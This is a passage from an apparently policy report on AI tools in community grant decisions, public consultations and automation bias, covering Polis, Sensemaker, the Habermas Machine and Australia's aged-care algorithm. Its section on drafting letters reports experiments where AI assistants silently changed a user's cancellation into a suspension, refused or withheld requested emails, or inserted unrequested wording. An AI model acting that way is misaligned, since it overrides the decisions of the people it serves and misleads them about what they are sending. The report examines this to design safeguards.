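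Both bodies could learn what their tools miss by checking random samples of what the tools reject. In the grants example, a sample of 30 from the 300 rejected applications has about a one-in-five chance of containing none of the 15 that the panel would have funded. With a sample of 60, the chance falls to about 3%. Nine residents could split those 60 applications, spend a little over an hour each reading their share, and add any strong ones to the shortlist before the vote. The council should mix the sample in with shortlisted applications, since a panellist who knows that the tool rejected a project may look for reasons to agree.

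The benefits department would have to review some claims that its model did not select. This would burden more people with reviews, but the department could then compare the error rates of selected and unselected claims, and check whether the model selects disabled claimants more often than their error rate justifies. If the model is trained only on reviews it prompted, its training data will never include the errors it missed.

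The case for sampling rests more on arithmetic than on trials, but one practical example supports it. Without the Home Office's check of 203 live summaries, the only known error rate for the asylum tool would still be the 9% from the pilot.

A shortlist should also come with a statement of what it excludes. A panellist could read "300 applications not shown, including 70 of the 90 from groups without paid staff" in five seconds, and it might well prompt her to open a few. Only common sense supports this practice so far, but that is enough reason to adopt it because it takes so little effort.

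### Drafts that change the decision

After the panel votes, somebody has to turn its decision into a letter. Suppose the panel awards the lunch club half the cost of the cooker, on condition that a qualified fitter installs it. The drafting tool instead produces a polite letter inviting the club to apply again once it has found a fitter, and if a clerk sends it, the club won't get the grant the panel awarded.

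Some officials who decide people's cases already have access to such tools. Tuckett's inspectors found that asylum officials had used Copilot and ChatGPT inappropriately in decision letters and interviews, though managers said they had dealt with it. Judges in the immigration tribunals are allowed to use a restricted version of Copilot to list the disputed issues in a case and add them to a decision template, according to Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals*. They may not use it for analysis, and they remain solely responsible for their judgments. But if Copilot leaves an issue off the list, the template will omit it too, and the judge will have to remember it unaided.

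In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) tested what people do when a draft departs from their instructions. In July 2026, 360 American adults played an investor with $10,000 in a start-up. Each worked with an AI assistant on a letter recommending the start-up to other investors. In the scenario, the lead investor then pulled out $6,000. All 360 chose to withdraw completely, signed a statement giving a reason, and told the assistant to write a cancellation letter.

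In one group of 60 people, the assistant wrote a letter that only suspended the investment. It did not mention the change, and 45 people sent the letter. In the other groups, the assistant complied, objected or asked permission to give its view.

| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrote the cancellation | 88% | 0% | 12% |
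| Questioned the decision, citing the participant's own earlier reason | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| Questioned the decision in general terms | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Asked whether the participant wanted its view | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| Openly resisted | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Wrote a suspension instead | 12% | 75% | 13% |

When the assistant objected openly, many people sent nothing, but every letter they did send carried out their decision. With the silent change, nearly as many people sent a letter as when the assistant complied, and they were no more likely to feel that it had questioned their decision.

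When Yang asked the 45 people what they wanted after they had sent the letter, 34 said a suspension and only 11 still wanted to cancel, so not all of them can be said to have acted against their own wishes. Because Yang asked only afterwards, it is unclear whether the draft persuaded the 34, whether they had already been wavering, or whether they adjusted their wishes to fit what they had done. Wavering was common even among people who received the letter they had asked for, 43% of whom said afterwards that they would rather suspend.

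The design also limits how far the result applies to a council. The researchers scripted the assistant's replies in advance. Participants could approve the letter, ask for changes or hold it, but they could not edit it, and a clerk who could might do better. The story was fictional, and participants had no money at stake. Yang also left out 125 of the 485 people who finished, because many had completed the task suspiciously fast during a fault on the recruitment platform. Including them hardly alters the result for the silent change, with 11% sending a cancellation.

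Real models sometimes make such changes unprompted. Yang had six models help a simulated founder think through taking a company public. The founder then decided to stay private and asked for an email telling the board. Of 90 responses, 36 were emails that announced a pause, a delay or a plan to resume later, 45 refused or withheld the email, and 9 did what the founder asked. In another scenario, about a dismissed employee, 71 of the 197 messages the models wrote contained changes nobody had requested. Most added an apology or a conciliatory tone. In a refusal letter, such a change could lead the applicant to expect money next year.

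The test was built around a change of mind, so these figures are not error rates for everyday letters. In the dismissal scenario, the five models that Yang tested without any earlier conversation wrote all 130 messages. Yang counted whether they produced a message, not whether the wording was faithful, but the result is a reason to give a drafting tool only the recorded decision instead of the panel's whole discussion.

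One safeguard is for the panel to write down its decision and reasons before anyone sees a draft. As in the Colombian case, this gives evidence that people reached their own view, but it may not stop them from sending an altered letter. Yang's participants had already chosen to withdraw and signed a reason, yet most of those who received the altered draft still sent it. They had only picked one of two ready-made statements, so writing reasons in their own words might have made them more alert, but the experiment did not test that.

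Someone therefore has to compare the earlier record with the draft, and the software can make that easy. It can copy the outcome, the amount and the conditions from the panel's vote into the letter, so that the model writes only the text around them. Yang recommends that an assistant disclose any material departure in a notice separate from the draft and get explicit approval for it. The study did not test such a notice either, but the faithful letters in the groups that faced open objections suggest that visible disagreement does less damage than a silent change.

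For the lunch club, the screen would show "half the cost, if a qualified fitter installs the cooker" directly above the draft. A clerk would see within a few seconds that a letter inviting the club to apply again does not match it.

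## Designing tools for consultations, assemblies and community budgets

When a tool helps a group form its view, there may be no earlier decision to check the tool's output against, whereas a clerk can check a letter against the panel vote that came before it. Somebody has to choose the question, decide how much agreement is enough and put the result into words. Each of these steps can alter what the group appears to want without changing any member's mind.

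Suppose the council asks all residents what the grants should pay for before applications open. Thousands reply, and nobody can read every response. Software therefore selects which suggestions residents see, identifies where they agree and writes the summary that the nine panellists take into their first meeting.

### How Polis turns votes into points of agreement

Polis is open-source software for consultations. Participants write short statements and vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on other people's, one at a time, but cannot reply to them. Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues (2021), who helped build the method, describe it in *Polis*. At every stage, somebody else makes a choice for the participants.

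| Stage | What happens | The judgement in it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Collecting statements | The convener, meaning the body that runs the consultation, writes some opening statements and participants add more | Which statements to admit |
| Showing them | The software picks each person's next statement, favouring new, divisive and well-liked ones | What deserves people's attention |
| Recording votes | "Agree" counts as 1, "disagree" as −1 and "pass" as 0, and a statement's average vote fills the gap for anyone who did not see it | Leaving out people who voted fewer than seven times |
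| Drawing a map | Principal component analysis compresses the votes into two dimensions, so that people who vote alike sit close together | Treating two dimensions as enough |
| Forming groups | A method called k-means tries two to five groups and keeps the number that makes them most compact and distinct | The method and the permitted numbers |
| Finding agreement | A formula ranks statements by how far every group agrees with them | The formula, and how far down the list consensus ends |

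In 2015 a public consultation in Taiwan used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber. Close to 2,000 people took part and wrote nearly 200 statements. Moderators removed statements they found unclear, irrelevant or repetitive, and the software left out people who had cast fewer than seven votes, so the analysis covered 98 statements and 1,238 people. The analysis found one group that supported Uber and one that opposed it, but almost everyone agreed that the government should use Uber's arrival to improve taxis.

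The wording of a statement affected whether people agreed with it. People on the taxi side tended to reject a statement that taxi drivers have bad manners, but they did not dispute that the service could improve. If moderators had admitted only the first statement, the results would have shown disagreement even though the two sides partly agreed.

### Who chooses the statements

Gelauff's *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) examined 119 Polis consultations and found that conveners had typically written 23 statements before anyone else voted. Conveners also rejected about 45% of the statements participants submitted, though a few very large consultations account for much of that figure. Polis doesn't tell participants whether the convener accepted their statement.

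A high rejection rate does not prove censorship. Participants passed on rejected statements more often than on others in the same consultation, which is consistent with the rejected statements being confusing or off topic. But this comparison only includes statements with at least ten votes, so it excludes those that conveners removed before anyone saw them.

The software then shows some of the admitted statements much more than others. One part of its formula estimates support as the number of agreements plus one, divided by the number of votes plus two, and later squares the result. After ten votes, a statement that everyone likes has an estimate of 11/12 and one that everyone dislikes has 1/12. Squaring makes Polis 121 times as likely to show the popular statement next, if the two are otherwise equal. This spares people from reading many bad ideas, but ten early voters can cause Polis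 to rarely show a statement that the next hundred would have supported.

Between March 2025 and July 2026, a bug gave every statement the same chance instead, so the process participants got differed from the one a convener would have expected from the documentation. The council should therefore save the settings and a log of what each person saw, which Gelauff says the published data almost never contain.

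### How many camps there are

The Computational Democracy Project, the nonprofit that maintains Polis, tells users in *Opinion Groups* that there is no one right way to detect groups, and that k-means is an old, simple method that can find only limited kinds of pattern.

Of 114 consultations in Gelauff's data, 85 ended with two groups. The software's minimum is two groups, so even a community that largely agrees will normally appear divided. The number also depends on earlier groupings, because each recalculation starts from the one before. When Gelauff regrouped people using only the final votes, the number of groups stayed the same in 70 of 112 consultations, rose in 33 and fell in 9. Neither count is the correct one. If a council finds two groups, they may result from how the software works rather than from a division among residents.

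*Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* (2026) makes the more basic objection that principal component analysis was not designed for agree-or-disagree data, and that k-means can put a person in a group whose centre is far from her own views. It suggests methods that aim to represent everyone fairly. There is some evidence that the choice of method matters to participants. In a randomised trial that Gelauff cites, people felt better represented by a summary from a method based on voting theory than by the one from Polis.

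### How a threshold changes the reported consensus

To rank points of agreement, Polis multiplies the estimated support in each group. If *A* is the number of people in group *g* who agree with statement *s*, and *N* is the number who voted on it, the score is

$$C(s)=\prod_{g}\frac{A_g(s)+1}{N_g(s)+2}$$

The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus* explains that this lets a small, united group keep a statement from scoring highly, even if every other group supports it. Suppose 100 residents vote on three uses for the grants, and Polis divides them into groups of 80 and 20.

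| Use of the money | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | Everyone | Polis score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment that clubs share | 60 of 80 (75%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 74% | 0.51 |
| Street festivals | 76 of 80 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 80% | 0.21 |
| Volunteers' bus fares | 48 of 80 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 64% | 0.46 |

The same votes can produce different points of consensus, depending on how the council defines the term. If consensus means that 60% of all residents agree, the council can report three points. Raising the threshold to 70% removes the bus fares, and raising it to 80% leaves only the festivals, which four-fifths of the smaller group did not support. The stricter threshold has therefore produced the most divisive result. If the council instead requires 60% agreement in each group, it reports the equipment and the bus fares, and at 70% in each group it reports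 only the equipment.

Tools and their users set different thresholds for counting a statement as agreed. *The Crowd Wisdom Project uses Polis, the AI-driven consensus-finding software*, a 2022 blog post, describes a "Majority" list in Polis that starts at 60%. Extinction Rebellion UK's *Post-Assembly Polis Report* covers a vote by 858 supporters on 34 statements from one of the movement's assemblies. "Agree" was the most common answer to every statement, but 14 statements had less than 60% agreement. The movement could have reported agreement on all 34 statements by counting the most common answer, or on 20 by requiring 60%.

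Even with the Polis score, somebody has to decide how far down the ranking to read. The score also depends on the number of groups, so a statement with 80% support in every group scores about 0.64 with two groups and 0.33 with five.

Residents' agreement with proposals doesn't show which ones matter most to them. They can agree with better roads, more restaurants and a new museum without saying which they would give up. Small and colleagues acknowledge that Polis does poorly on questions that ask people to rank options.

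### Summarising what the public wrote

Polis analyses only votes, whereas language models can analyse the text itself, including long letters and transcripts that nobody has voted on.

Talk to the City, a tool from the nonprofit AI Objectives Institute, extracts individual claims from what people wrote or said, groups them by topic and links each one to the original quotation. As with summaries of a single application, the links help readers notice when a claim distorts the original more than when something has been left out.

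Sensemaker, from Google's technology incubator Jigsaw, combines text and votes. According to Jigsaw (2024), a language model sorts statements into topics and describes up to five themes in each subtopic without using the votes. A separate step uses only the votes to select statements that show common ground or disagreement, leaving out those with fewer than 20 votes, and the model summarises the selection with citations. In the code for one version, quoted in nishio's *SensemakerにYouTubeの高評価だけ入れたらどうなる?* (roughly, "What happens if you give Sensemaker only YouTube likes?"), a statement needs 70% agreement to count as common ground. Given YouTube data with likes but no dislikes, Sensemaker classed almost every comment with enough likes as common ground, although the data could not show whether people disagreed.

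Jigsaw's first large public trial was in Bowling Green, Kentucky. The surrounding Warren County expects to grow from about 150,000 people to 233,000 by 2050. PBS reports that the county's leader, Doug Gorman, had already gathered around 100 community leaders to plan for this when Jigsaw approached him. Over 33 days in 2025, 7,890 residents used Polis to cast more than a million votes on 3,940 ideas. Apolitical's *Using AI to make sense of nearly 8000 residents ideas* reports that Sensemaker sorted the ideas into 12 topics and about 70 subtopics in minutes, a job that would have taken a team days or weeks by hand.

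The public website, *We Asked. You answered*, marks AI-written summaries with an asterisk and advises readers to verify conclusions before using them for decisions. This advice is sensible because, according to Jigsaw, repeated runs put a statement in the same topics about 90% of the time, so another run could move roughly 390 of the 3,940 ideas to different topics. The consultation stored no demographic data, which protected participants' privacy but made it impossible to check whether they resembled the other 95% of the county.

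People wrote the recommendations. According to Warren County's *BG2050 Strategic Plan* (2026), volunteers in eight groups reviewed the public's ideas alongside their own. A local strategy firm and a steering committee then combined the results into nine priorities. Entertainment venues had attracted 330 ideas, more than any other subtopic, but the plan's first priority is telling a consistent story about the region, so the volunteers evidently did not just copy the tool's list. A resident could still fairly ask how much a million votes had changed the plan.

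The UK government's Consult has been compared more directly with human analysts. In its first live use, in 2025, it analysed more than 2,000 responses to a Scottish Government consultation about non-surgical cosmetic procedures. The tool proposed themes for each open question, officials corrected the list, and the tool then assigned responses to the themes. Officials also reviewed the responses themselves.

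The government described the tool's results as nearly identical to the officials'. The published evaluation gave the tool an F1 score of 0.76 for assigning themes to individual responses. F1 combines the share of the tool's labels that were right with the share of the right labels it found, and a perfect match scores 1. Both descriptions can be true, because mistakes in labelling individual responses may cancel out in the count of how many people raised each theme.

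That level of agreement is enough for finding the most common concerns, but it is less reassuring for a theme that only a dozen people raised. Consult also can't count a theme that is missing from its list, so the officials' review of the list matters more than their check of the totals. For a stronger test, a council should ask analysts to label a sample of responses before they see the tool's labels. If analysts see those labels first, some of the agreement may come from automation bias.

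### Whether minority views survive a summary

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) is the largest test so far of how well AI summaries represent people's opinions. It collected 3,000 opinions on ten public questions and had 4,500 other people judge AI summaries of them. It used those judgements to train a scoring model, which then rated from 0 to 1 how well summaries from 18 language models represented each opinion.

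For two of the questions, the researchers gathered 1,000 opinions each and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. All 18 models represented the people who said yes less well than everyone else. The gap was up to 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI changes lives. By comparison, the overall scores of the best and worst models differed by about 0.07.

The researchers then defined minorities by content, using software to find opinions unlike the rest. One respondent, for example, thought tariffs were good because they restarted conversations about race. The average gaps were 0.03 and 0.04. When they chose opinions at random instead, the gap was only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size did not explain the losses.

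The scoring model is the weak point. The correlation between its ratings and people's was only about 0.48, although the best general-purpose model reached only around 0.20. People who felt they were in a minority often wrote hesitantly, and hesitant opinions may have been harder for the scoring model to match with any summary. The models were also from 2025. Still, the gap appeared under both definitions, even though the two groups had almost no one in common.

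*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) supports wider use of AI in public discussion but warns about false consensus and about summaries that depend on the order in which a model reads contributions. The benchmark, however, found that order had no meaningful effect, and that summary quality stopped improving once a model received more than about 100 opinions. A council could therefore summarise a large consultation in batches, with one batch for the opinions furthest from the rest, though nobody has shown that this closes the gap.

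### The Habermas Machine and AI-drafted group statements

A group statement does more than summarize what people think, because they are supposed to endorse it. AI-drafted group statements became widely known through the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind presented in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). The system is named after Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher who argued that legitimate decisions come from free and reasoned discussion.

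The experiments involved 5,734 people in the UK, mostly in small groups. Each participant wrote an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age. One language model drafted several possible group statements, and another predicted how each participant would rank them. A voting rule combined the predicted rankings to choose a winner. Participants then criticised the winning draft, the system revised it, and they judged the result.

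Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Outside judges also rated the machine's statements clearer and fairer, and groups were less divided after the process than before. Text analysis suggested that the revised statements gave weight to dissenters' criticisms while following the majority. Tessler and colleagues repeated the exercise with a virtual citizens' assembly of about 200 people, recruited to resemble the UK population, and found similar results.

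A preference of 56% to 44% is modest, and the human mediators were ordinary participants with a financial incentive, so the study does not show that the machine does better than a trained facilitator. The machine also did not check facts, so a group could agree on a statement based on a mistake.

A more fundamental objection is that participants never spoke to each other. If people should settle public questions by giving reasons and answering one another, a machine that collects opinions and returns agreeable text leaves out the essential step. Defenders can reply that most citizens never get to join a facilitated discussion. That argument is fair only where the alternative is no discussion, which is not the case for nine residents who can sit round a table.

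Later systems have not always kept the safeguards. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) trains a model with a prompt that asks for a "single, coherent consensus view". The model labels each opinion as agreeing, disagreeing or unclear, and follows whichever label covers more than half. If exactly half agree and fewer than half disagree, the prompt instructs the model to report disagreement. For example, if five of ten people agree, two disagree and three are unclear, the reported consensus is to disagree. Few participants would guess that their statement depended on such a rule.

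Fish and colleagues, in *Generative Social Choice* (2023), use a language model and voting theory to produce a short set of statements that together represent the participants, rather than a single statement. A set is harder to announce as an outcome, but it doesn't hide the participants' disagreement.

### Letting AI score or vote in community funding

In participatory budgeting, residents vote on how to spend part of a public budget. Few of them can study hundreds of proposals, and those who find time to vote may not be typical of residents as a whole. Some researchers therefore propose using AI to fill in the missing votes.

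Gudiño, Grandi and Hidalgo (2024), in *Large language models (LLMs) as agents for augmented democracy*, tested whether language models could predict people's policy choices, using Brazilians' choices between policies from the 2022 presidential election. The models predicted individual choices better than a rule that assumed people always side with their preferred candidate. Adding the predictions to a sample of real answers gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted than the sample alone.

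Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin has backed a different scheme, called deep funding, for paying open-source software projects. Competing AI models propose how to divide the money, human jurors judge a random selection of comparisons, and the models that best match the jurors' judgments determine the payments. This way, the jurors' values guide many more decisions than the jurors could make themselves.

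In the grants programme, the scheme would leave many applications unseen. The 400 applications form 79,800 pairs. If the panel compared 200 of these pairs at random, each application would appear once on average, but about 37% would not appear at all. The lunch club would therefore have a more than one-in-three chance of getting its answer without any resident having looked at its application.

*LLM Voting* (Yang, Dailisan and colleagues, 2024) compared how language models and people chose between city projects. The models' choices shifted with the voting method and the order of the list, and the paper warned that collective outcomes could become less diverse. Giving the models personas reduced some of the bias. These were older models, and newer ones may be more consistent.

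A more consistent model would still lack the experience that consultations are meant to collect. *DOCKET* (2026) compared AI-written comments on proposed US regulations with comments written by people. About 60% of the claims in the AI comments were about procedure, compared with 16% in the people's comments. Only 0.8% of the AI claims drew on experience. *DOCKET* concludes that the models cannot reflect all the groups who normally take part.

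Even an accurate prediction of somebody's vote is not equivalent to her voting, because she has not considered the question, cannot be persuaded by her neighbours and bears no responsibility for the result. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026) argue in *Understanding-First AI Engineering* that people need to understand trade-offs in order to govern themselves, even where AI produces and checks results more reliably than they could. This argument concerns the purpose of voting, so more accurate models would not refute it.

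If the tool had one vote beside the panel's nine, it would have a veto over the closest decisions, where residents' judgement matters most. A majority of ten is six, so a project with exactly five residents behind it would pass only with the tool's support.

The council could still use predictions at an earlier stage, to estimate which applications will divide the panel and schedule more time for them.

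### Rules for the nine-member panel

Polis could suit the citywide consultation before applications open, but not the panel's own vote, because it needs at least dozens of participants. The council should publish its question and its policy for admitting statements, and show the panel the statements it rejects. It should also set the consensus threshold before anyone sees the votes. Otherwise, officials can pick a threshold that supports the result they wanted, as the festival example shows.

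The panel then decides how to word its question. "Which projects would the neighbourhood miss most?" and "Which projects offer the best value?" will lead to different lists, so the residents should choose which to ask. The tool may suggest other wordings but should not select one.

Panellists should mark the applications separately before they see each other's marks, and the tool should show all nine marks instead of an average. Suppose five panellists give the lunch club 9 out of 10 and four give it 3, while six give the street festival 6 and three give it 7. Both projects average about 6.3, which hides that the panel broadly agrees about the festival but seriously disagrees about the lunch club.

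Meeting time should go to disagreements like that one. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (2025) describes how vTaiwan, the Taiwanese project that ran the Uber consultation, does this. Participants first vote in Polis, and people then meet in person to discuss the statements that divided the voters. A panellist who gave the cooker a 3 may have assumed that the club's last project was late because of carelessness. At a meeting, someone who had read about the flood could tell her that it caused the delay.

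If the tool drafts the panel's reasons, the residents need to be able to change any sentence, or discard the draft and have a clerk write a new one. Those who lost the vote should be able to add their own paragraph, which the tool must not edit. The Habermas Machine's round of criticism is a useful model, provided the panel can choose "none of these" when it votes on the text.

Finally, only the nine residents vote. An exception is most likely when projects tie at the bottom of the list. If 57 projects have clear support and eight more tie for the last three places with five votes each, somebody will suggest using the tool's score to separate them. The panel should instead discuss those eight and vote again.

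## Arranging the work so that people can disagree with the tool

Even if the nine residents have all the votes, they may not vote according to their own judgment. Suppose the tool forecasts that the lunch club will finish late, and a panellist suspects the forecast is unfair. To act on her suspicion, she needs to have read the application, know about the flood or be able to find out about it, and have time to look. The rules must let her change the result, and she must not expect trouble if the cooker then arrives late. If any of these conditions fails, she will probably go along with the tool.

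The council controls most of the conditions that affect whether panellists can disagree with the forecast. It decides when the forecast appears on screen, how many hours of reading to pay for, what panellists may change and how to treat a panellist who turns out to be wrong.

### How readily people follow wrong advice

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from medicine. Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2012) reviewed it in *Automation bias* and estimated that people were 26% more likely to make a wrong decision when a computer gave them wrong advice than when they had no advice.

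Experience only partly protects people from following a tool's mistakes. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists grade breast scans after seeing a grade that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggested grade was right, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When the suggested grade was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 45%.

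Training has limits too. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Doctors given advice with planted errors scored 73%, while those given advice without planted errors scored 85%.

A council also cannot assume that one of nine residents will notice a mistake. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) describes a simulated flight task in which pairs followed wrong prompts as often as people working alone, and missed just as many problems that the computer failed to flag. Warning participants about automation bias made them less likely to follow a wrong prompt but no less likely to miss an unflagged problem. Nine residents reading separately may do better than two people watching the same screen, but the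 experiment gives no reason to count on it.

Two studies closer to public administration are more encouraging. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, ran three experiments in the Netherlands on decisions about teachers' contracts. Participants saw a predicted score for each teacher and other evidence that gave them reason to doubt it. Some believed an algorithm had produced the score, while others believed a human expert had.

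In the first experiment, with 605 people, participants followed the algorithm no more than they followed the expert. The second, with 904, found the same. It also tested selective adherence, the habit of following advice mainly when it fits a stereotype. Participants followed a score more readily when it matched a stereotype about the teacher's ethnic group, whether the score came from the algorithm or the expert. The third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor selective adherence.

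The experiments compared deference to an algorithm with deference to an expert, so these null results don't show that participants resisted bad scores. A council that replaced its tool with a consultant's marks out of 100 might find that people still defer to bad scores. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also ran the third experiment soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. They suggest that the scandal had made civil servants alert to discrimination. If so, the effect could return as memories fade.

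The other study, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), looked at real decisions by staff who answer calls about possible child abuse or neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff see a risk score from 1 to 20 and decide whether to investigate. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong, and for a while nobody knew. The study compared the staff's decisions with both the scores they saw and the scores they should have seen. The staff had changed their decisions when the tool was introduced, so they were not ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

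The most likely reason is that they could compare the score with the caller's account, which they had already heard, and with the family's records, which they could look up themselves. The radiologists could see the scan too, but they saw the suggested grade before forming their own view of it. The study cannot prove that this was the reason, because the faulty scores were not assigned at random and the two jobs differ in many other ways.

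### Reading the case before seeing the tool's answer

Designers can try to reproduce the screeners' position by making people think before the advice appears. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways to do this in *To Trust or to Think*. They asked 199 people which ingredient to replace in a meal to cut its carbohydrates while keeping its flavour. One interface made participants answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and then let them revise, another showed the suggestion only if they asked, and the third made them wait for it.

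All three interfaces work by interrupting the habit of accepting whatever is on the screen. Together they reduced, but did not eliminate, reliance on wrong suggestions, compared with interfaces that showed the suggestion at once with an explanation or a confidence level. The benefit went mainly to people who already enjoy effortful thinking, and participants gave the lowest ratings to the interfaces that reduced this reliance most. A council that chooses software by asking panellists which version they like may therefore pick the one that leads them to accept the most wrong suggestions.

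In *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato and colleagues tested how the timing of an AI's advice affects professionals. Nineteen veterinary radiologists read X-rays and saw the AI's findings either from the start or only after recording a provisional answer. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found the AI less useful and, when they disagreed with it, were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Answering first took no extra time overall.

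So the order of viewing can make people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. Whether that helps depends on how often the tool is right *when the two disagree*. Take 100 yes-or-no forecasts on which a panellist's first answer differs from the tool's:

| Tool is right in | She gives way 90% of the time | She gives way 60% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 70 of the 100 | 66 right | 54 right |
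| 30 of the 100 | 34 right | 46 right |

By relying on her own judgment, she gets 12 fewer answers right if the tool is usually right in these disputes, and 12 more if it is usually wrong. A tool can be right in 80% of all cases and still be wrong in most of the disputes, because a good panellist disagrees with it mainly when she has noticed something. The council would have to check past projects to see how often the tool was right in such disputes.

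Later experiments give more support to having people answer before they see the tool's advice, when that advice is wrong. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (2024), Agudo and colleagues had people judge defendants with the help of a supposed AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy, particularly when participants saw it before making their own judgement. But people who answer first can still be misled. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in an image, first alone and then with an AI. Accuracy improved overall, but in 7% of cases wrong advice led an expert to abandon a correct answer. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the errors worse.

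Nobody can score answers to whether a cooker matters more than a festival, so the argument about accuracy doesn't apply. But the city asked for the residents' own view, so panellists should mark each application before the tool shows its evidence for and against. They already have to mark before seeing each other's marks, so the same screen can enforce both rules. For the forecast of a finishing date, the council could show the range straight away if tests on past projects find that the tool is usually right when people disagree with it.

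### Why an explanation is often not enough

In most experiments, explaining an AI's recommendation has not helped people judge whether to believe it. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. Yet vendors often offer explanations as the remedy, on the grounds that a panellist who can see why the tool forecast a late finish can judge whether to believe the forecast.

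Vasconcelos and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023) that this happens because people weigh the effort of checking an answer against what they gain from it. Across five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with an AI's help. Explanations did reduce reliance on wrong answers when they made checking much easier than solving the maze unaided, but most explanations don't make checking that much easier. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) similarly argues that an explanation improves decisions only if it lets the reader verify the answer.

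Explanations are unusually easy to check in a maze, because anyone can trace the suggested path and see whether it hits a wall. An explanation such as "Forecast late because the last project finished six months late" doesn't allow the same check. The panellist can confirm that the last project was late, and will then probably trust the forecast more, even though the tool didn't take into account the flood that caused the delay. An explanation directs her attention to what the tool considered, but her best grounds for disagreeing are often things it never received. A link to the club's own account of the delay would help her more than a better explanation of the model.

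### The hours that a judgement takes

Reading an application takes ten minutes. Checking a claim in the tool's output and writing down a reason takes perhaps five more. At 15 minutes per application, a panellist who reads all 400 needs 100 hours.

If the council pays each panellist for 20 hours, she has three minutes for each of the 400 applications, less than a third of the time it takes to read one. She could instead read 80 properly and leave the other 320 to the tool or her colleagues. Asking her to "review the tool's output carefully" doesn't give her more time.

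If the nine panellists share the reading, their combined 180 hours are enough for 720 full readings, so every application can have one careful reader and 320 can have a second.

| Readers for each application | Total time | Hours for each of nine panellists | People needed at 20 hours each |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 100 hours | 11 | 5 |
| 2 | 200 hours | 22 | 10 |
| 3 | 300 hours | 33 | 15 |
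| 9 | 900 hours | 100 | 45 |

So the panel could give every application two readers if each panellist worked a little over two extra hours. If the two readers disagree about a quarter of the applications, and a third panellist reads those, the total comes to 225 hours, or 25 hours per panellist. Volunteers could realistically do that over several weeks. The other six or seven panellists would still have to trust their colleagues' reading, but they could question them at the meeting.

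A council that can't spare 25 hours could accept fewer applications, ask for a one-page outline first, or use a published formula to award the smallest grants. But it can't keep the 20 hours and the 400 applications and still claim that each panellist has judged them all.

### Australia's Integrated Assessment Tool

Giving staff time to assess a case is no use if they cannot change the tool's result. Australia's aged-care assessors may spend up to three hours with a client who has complex needs, yet they cannot alter the level of ongoing home support that an algorithm assigns. The eight levels range from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone’s listening*. An error of one level can change a client's funding by A$5,300 to A$20,000.

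The assessor enters a client's answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool, a digital questionnaire that incorporates 11 established clinical tests. One algorithm converts the answers into a funding level and another sets the client's place in the queue. The assessor can also type notes, which the algorithm does not use but which help her write the support plan afterwards. An official called an assessment delegate then approves the result.

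The department had earlier left open a different arrangement. In a national trial that began in April 2023, it collected 22,002 assessments, and it hired the consultancy Taylor Fry to review the data. In the review, which the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law, the consultants expected further testing to determine how far a human decision-maker would keep final responsibility for funding. They mainly assessed whether the data could support a classification running alongside funding assessments in its first year. They treated the possibility that a person would still make the final funding decision as an important condition of their opinion, and their brief did not cover whether the system was good enough to remove that person.

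The government nevertheless decided around the time of the 2024–25 budget to remove the power to override, according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, an account of a Senate hearing. Assessors had this power during the trials. From 1 November 2025, a new edition of the assessment manual restricted overrides to residential care and short-term programmes such as end-of-life care. An assessor who thought a client rated level 3 needed level 4 could no longer change the rating.

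#### The department's case for consistency

The department told senators that under the old system, people with similar needs received very different support depending on where they lived and who assessed them. In 2024–25, assessors approved about 20–25% of home-care packages at the highest level nationally, but as many as 60% in some jurisdictions. Differences in need could explain part of that gap, but hardly all of it. Money spent on one client beyond her needs is also unavailable to someone waiting. Head Topics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*, a summary of an ABC News story, reports that more than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help in June 2026.

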